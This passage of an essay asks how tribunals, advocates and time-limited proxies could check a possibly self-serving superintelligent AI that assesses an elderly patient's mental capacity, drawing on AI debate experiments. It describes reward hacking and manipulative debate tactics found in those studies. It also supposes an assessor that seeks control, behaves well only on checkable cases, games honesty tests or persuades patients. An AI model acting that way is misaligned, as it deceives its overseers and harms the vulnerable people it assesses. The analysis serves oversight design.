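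An advocate can't be the assessor, because it would argue just as hard for a woman who lacked capacity as for one who had it. If it were the better arguer, it might win her the right to go home to a danger she couldn't understand. An advocate needs an opponent, and someone else has to decide between them.

### What experiments on AI debate have found

Researchers have tested something close to such a tribunal. In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less able judge decides which is right. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one AI adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

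In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. They chose participants with strong views on the subject, half mainstream and half sceptical. The latest and broadest experiment is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It tested 507 people and several AI models on scientific and technological developments little known to the public, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters.

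| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | With a single adviser instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| People judging alone (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Not tested |
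| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 84.4%, then 76.6% |

Debate helped people in both experiments, and a single adviser did not. Rahman and colleagues found that when judges began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, about half of the judges gave up the right answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser and became less accurate as a result. These results are strong evidence against letting a tribunal hear only the care system.

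The improvement from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to begin with a false belief about the topic, so many started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages imply 92 judges, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6 per cent about one time in eleven. The voting groups are better evidence that people can use a debate to find the truth. They also suggest that a tribunal's members should vote separately, because discussing the case afterwards did not improve accuracy.

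Replacing the human tribunal with a weaker AI judge looks risky. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 but seems to have made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, although the drop could be due to chance. The score of one small model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

### Whether the abler system would win

A tribunal may believe the side that argues better, even if the other side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic. The tactics moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right.

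The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But the debaters were present-day models following written instructions. A superintelligent system could find tactics that nobody has thought to test, and choose ones to suit the three people on Mrs Pryce's tribunal.

Training an AI system to win a weaker judge's approval can make that judge less reliable. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. When a critic argued against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every time. A limit of up to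 150 words fixed this, though it could also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated point. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

What the judge does with the arguments may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic puzzles. A critic helped the weaker judge in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge mostly treated its words as testimony. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, with no measurable gain from further rebuttals.

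The main difficulty for Mrs Pryce's tribunal is checking what the two systems claim. If they argue about thousands of interactions that no human can follow, the tribunal can only decide which system sounds more trustworthy. But if her advocate says that changing one tablet would remove most of the danger, the tribunal can ask a pharmacist, or order the change and see whether she walks more steadily. The advocate is therefore most useful when it can reduce the dispute to a small claim that people can test, though some disputes may not contain such a claim.

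The experiments also used questions with known answers. Nobody has shown that debate helps judges decide how much understanding is enough. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which oversight succeeded less often as the system being overseen became more capable.

### If the superintelligent assessor is honest

A defender of the care system could say that these safeguards protect Mrs Pryce from an assessor who is better than any of her protectors. Human assessors disagree with one another, miss a lot of incapacity and dislike being blamed. An honest superintelligent assessor might make far fewer mistakes, and every safeguard that lets people overrule it would add some human mistakes.

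Forethought, a research group, similarly argues that handing the long-term future to AI systems need not produce a perfect result, only a better one than the alternative. For capacity assessment, the alternative is human assessment, which doesn't set a very high standard.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest system misjudges 2 per cent of people with capacity and 2 per cent of those without, while a self-serving system finds that everyone lacks capacity. A human tribunal reviews every finding of incapacity and is right 65 per cent of the time, about as often as the best voting groups in the experiments. Its mistakes are unrelated to the system's.

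| | System alone | With a tribunal that can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest system: false findings per 1,000 people with capacity | 20 | 7 |
| Honest system: missed incapacities per 1,000 people without it | 20 | 363 |
| Self-serving system: false findings | 1,000 | 350 |
| Self-serving system: missed incapacities | 0 | 350 |

If both errors are equally bad and both groups are the same size, this tribunal is worth having only if the system is more than about 52 per cent likely to be self-serving. If the tribunal is right 80 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to about 23 per cent. A weak tribunal is therefore a poor safeguard against a system that is probably honest. The case for one depends mainly on how uncertain people are about the system's honesty, and on whether they think taking a decision away from a capable person is the worse error.

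It would be hard to tell whether a superintelligent assessor was honest. A good record on cases that people can check would offer only limited reassurance, because a clever system with something to gain would behave well on those cases. A better test would be to run the experiment suggested for clinicians on real patients, telling the system in advance whether it or an unconnected provider would decide for a patient found to lack capacity. If the system finds incapacity more often when it would be the one deciding, it is probably serving its own interest. People could compare the two rates without understanding any of the individual findings. A very able system could still defeat the test by finding incapacity too often in both groups, so equal rates would not prove that it was honest.

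Even an honest and accurate assessor might not be enough. Rost describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that power never harms them. On this view, Mrs Pryce has a complaint against a perfect assessor that nobody can overrule. Most people would probably accept some loss of freedom in return for far fewer mistakes, but some of them might not accept it in decisions about their own homes.

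### Letting the choice stand

The simplest arrangement is a fixed rule that a choice stands without assessment when only a superintelligent system could assess the person's understanding of it. Humans would still assess capacity for decisions they can follow.

The rule resembles an existing movement in disability law. *Legal Capacity for All* (2024) describes an approach that gives people with cognitive disabilities a right to support in making decisions, instead of a guardian as under older laws. The fixed rule goes further than the English courts have. In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), Mr Justice Hayden said that the instinct to protect people from even potentially catastrophic decisions must never eclipse their right to decide, but he was speaking of people who have capacity.

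A fixed rule would harm people who lack capacity. In the invented hospital where 100 people refuse treatment, an assessment wrongly found 6 incapable and correctly found 36 incapable. The rule would spare the 6 a false finding but leave the 36 with choices they lacked the capacity to make. Following it would amount to abandoning a woman who thinks her gangrenous feet are healing. Support might help some of the 36 understand, but someone with a fixed delusion may refuse the support too.

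A defender of the rule can reply that it applies only where no human can tell who the 36 are, and that people who can't check the findings can't be sure only 6 are false. This reply is fair when the choice is between two places to live, but much weaker when the person will die tonight.

The rule that Mrs Pryce's choice always stands also leaves her open to persuasion. A care system that favours the care home would no longer need a finding of incapacity if it could change her mind. Present AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters, and a superintelligent one might persuade her to ask for the care home within hours. Nobody would then assess her capacity, because she would have agreed to the move. The rule would therefore need a further safeguard, such as recording her choice before the system talks to her and having the advocate present whenever it does.

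### Removing the prize

The other arrangements try to stop a biased assessor from gaining control of the decision. The law could instead remove the incentive to seek control. If the system found that Mrs Pryce lacked capacity, the decision would pass for a limited time to a person she had chosen in advance, never to the system or its allies, and nobody could take an irreversible step.

AARP's *Adult Guardianship*, a policy statement from an American organisation for older people, already asks states to limit a guardian's emergency powers, end them when the emergency is over, guard against conflicts of interest, and leave the person every right that the court has not expressly given to the guardian. If the same limits applied when an AI assessed capacity, a person wrongly found to lack it would lose control over one decision for weeks, instead of losing control for the rest of her life.

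The person Mrs Pryce chooses must not stand to gain from a finding that she lacks capacity. *Conservatorships, Capacity, and Crystal Balls* (2014) describes families in which children ask a court for control over a parent they expect to inherit from. The parent may respond by cutting them out of her will, which they then dispute. One family, the Wagners, came before the Nebraska Supreme Court four times over more than a decade. Mrs Pryce should therefore choose someone while she clearly has capacity, preferably someone who neither inherits from her nor asked for the assessment.

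She might prefer to choose another AI system. *Tool or Colleague?* notes that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. Such a system would be patient and available at any hour. But if it came from the care system's developer, the decision would go back to an ally of the assessor.

Advice is a bigger weakness in the scheme. Mrs Pryce's friend is no better than she is at following thousands of interactions, so the friend will ask somebody what to do. If she asks the care system, it may determine her decision without holding any formal power. It could even find that Mrs Pryce lacks capacity *because* the friend is easier to persuade than she is. The friend should therefore also hear from the advocate, as the experiments with single advisers suggest.

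The system may also still have an interest in avoiding blame or freeing the bed, and a finding of incapacity might help with either. People with no friends would need a stranger from a public list. Barring irreversible steps works only if people can recognise them, so the law would need to list them plainly, for example selling the house, clearing it out, or operating on her brain.

### Mrs Pryce's discharge under two arrangements

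The care system has 150 words to explain to a tribunal why Mrs Pryce lacks capacity. It says she doesn't understand how her medicines, sleep and stairs will combine to kill her. Her advocate, also limited to 150 words, replies that nobody in the room understands this either, that she can repeat the prediction correctly, and that one tablet accounts for most of the danger.

The tribunal asks Mrs Pryce what she thinks will happen. She says that the machine predicts she will be dead by spring, that the prediction may well be right, and that she would still rather be in her own kitchen. A pharmacist confirms that the tablet can make people unsteady. The three members write down their votes before talking to each other. All find that the system has not shown that she lacks capacity, and she goes home with a different tablet.

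The case would be harder if there were no tablet. The care system might argue clearly that her summary leaves out something essential, and the advocate might argue just as clearly that it doesn't. The tribunal could not tell which was right. Because the care system has to prove incapacity, she would keep the right to decide, and that could be a mistake.

Suppose instead that the law bars the care system from deciding for Mrs Pryce when it finds that she lacks capacity. The finding takes effect at once, but the decision passes for six weeks to Doreen, a friend whom Mrs Pryce named five years ago. Nobody may sell the house or alter the kitchen during that time. Doreen listens to both systems, doesn't entirely follow either, and remembers how Mrs Pryce talked about the care home where her sister died. She sends Mrs Pryce home with an alarm and a carer in the mornings. Doreen's power ends after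 the six weeks, and the care system would then have to make its case again, with evidence of how Mrs Pryce had managed.

If the finding was false, Mrs Pryce has lost six weeks of formal control but very little of her life. If Doreen had been more anxious, Mrs Pryce would have spent those weeks in a care home, though she could still have returned to her own house. But the ban on irreversible steps can't protect her from all irreversible harm. If the system was right, she could still die on the kitchen floor in the fourth week.
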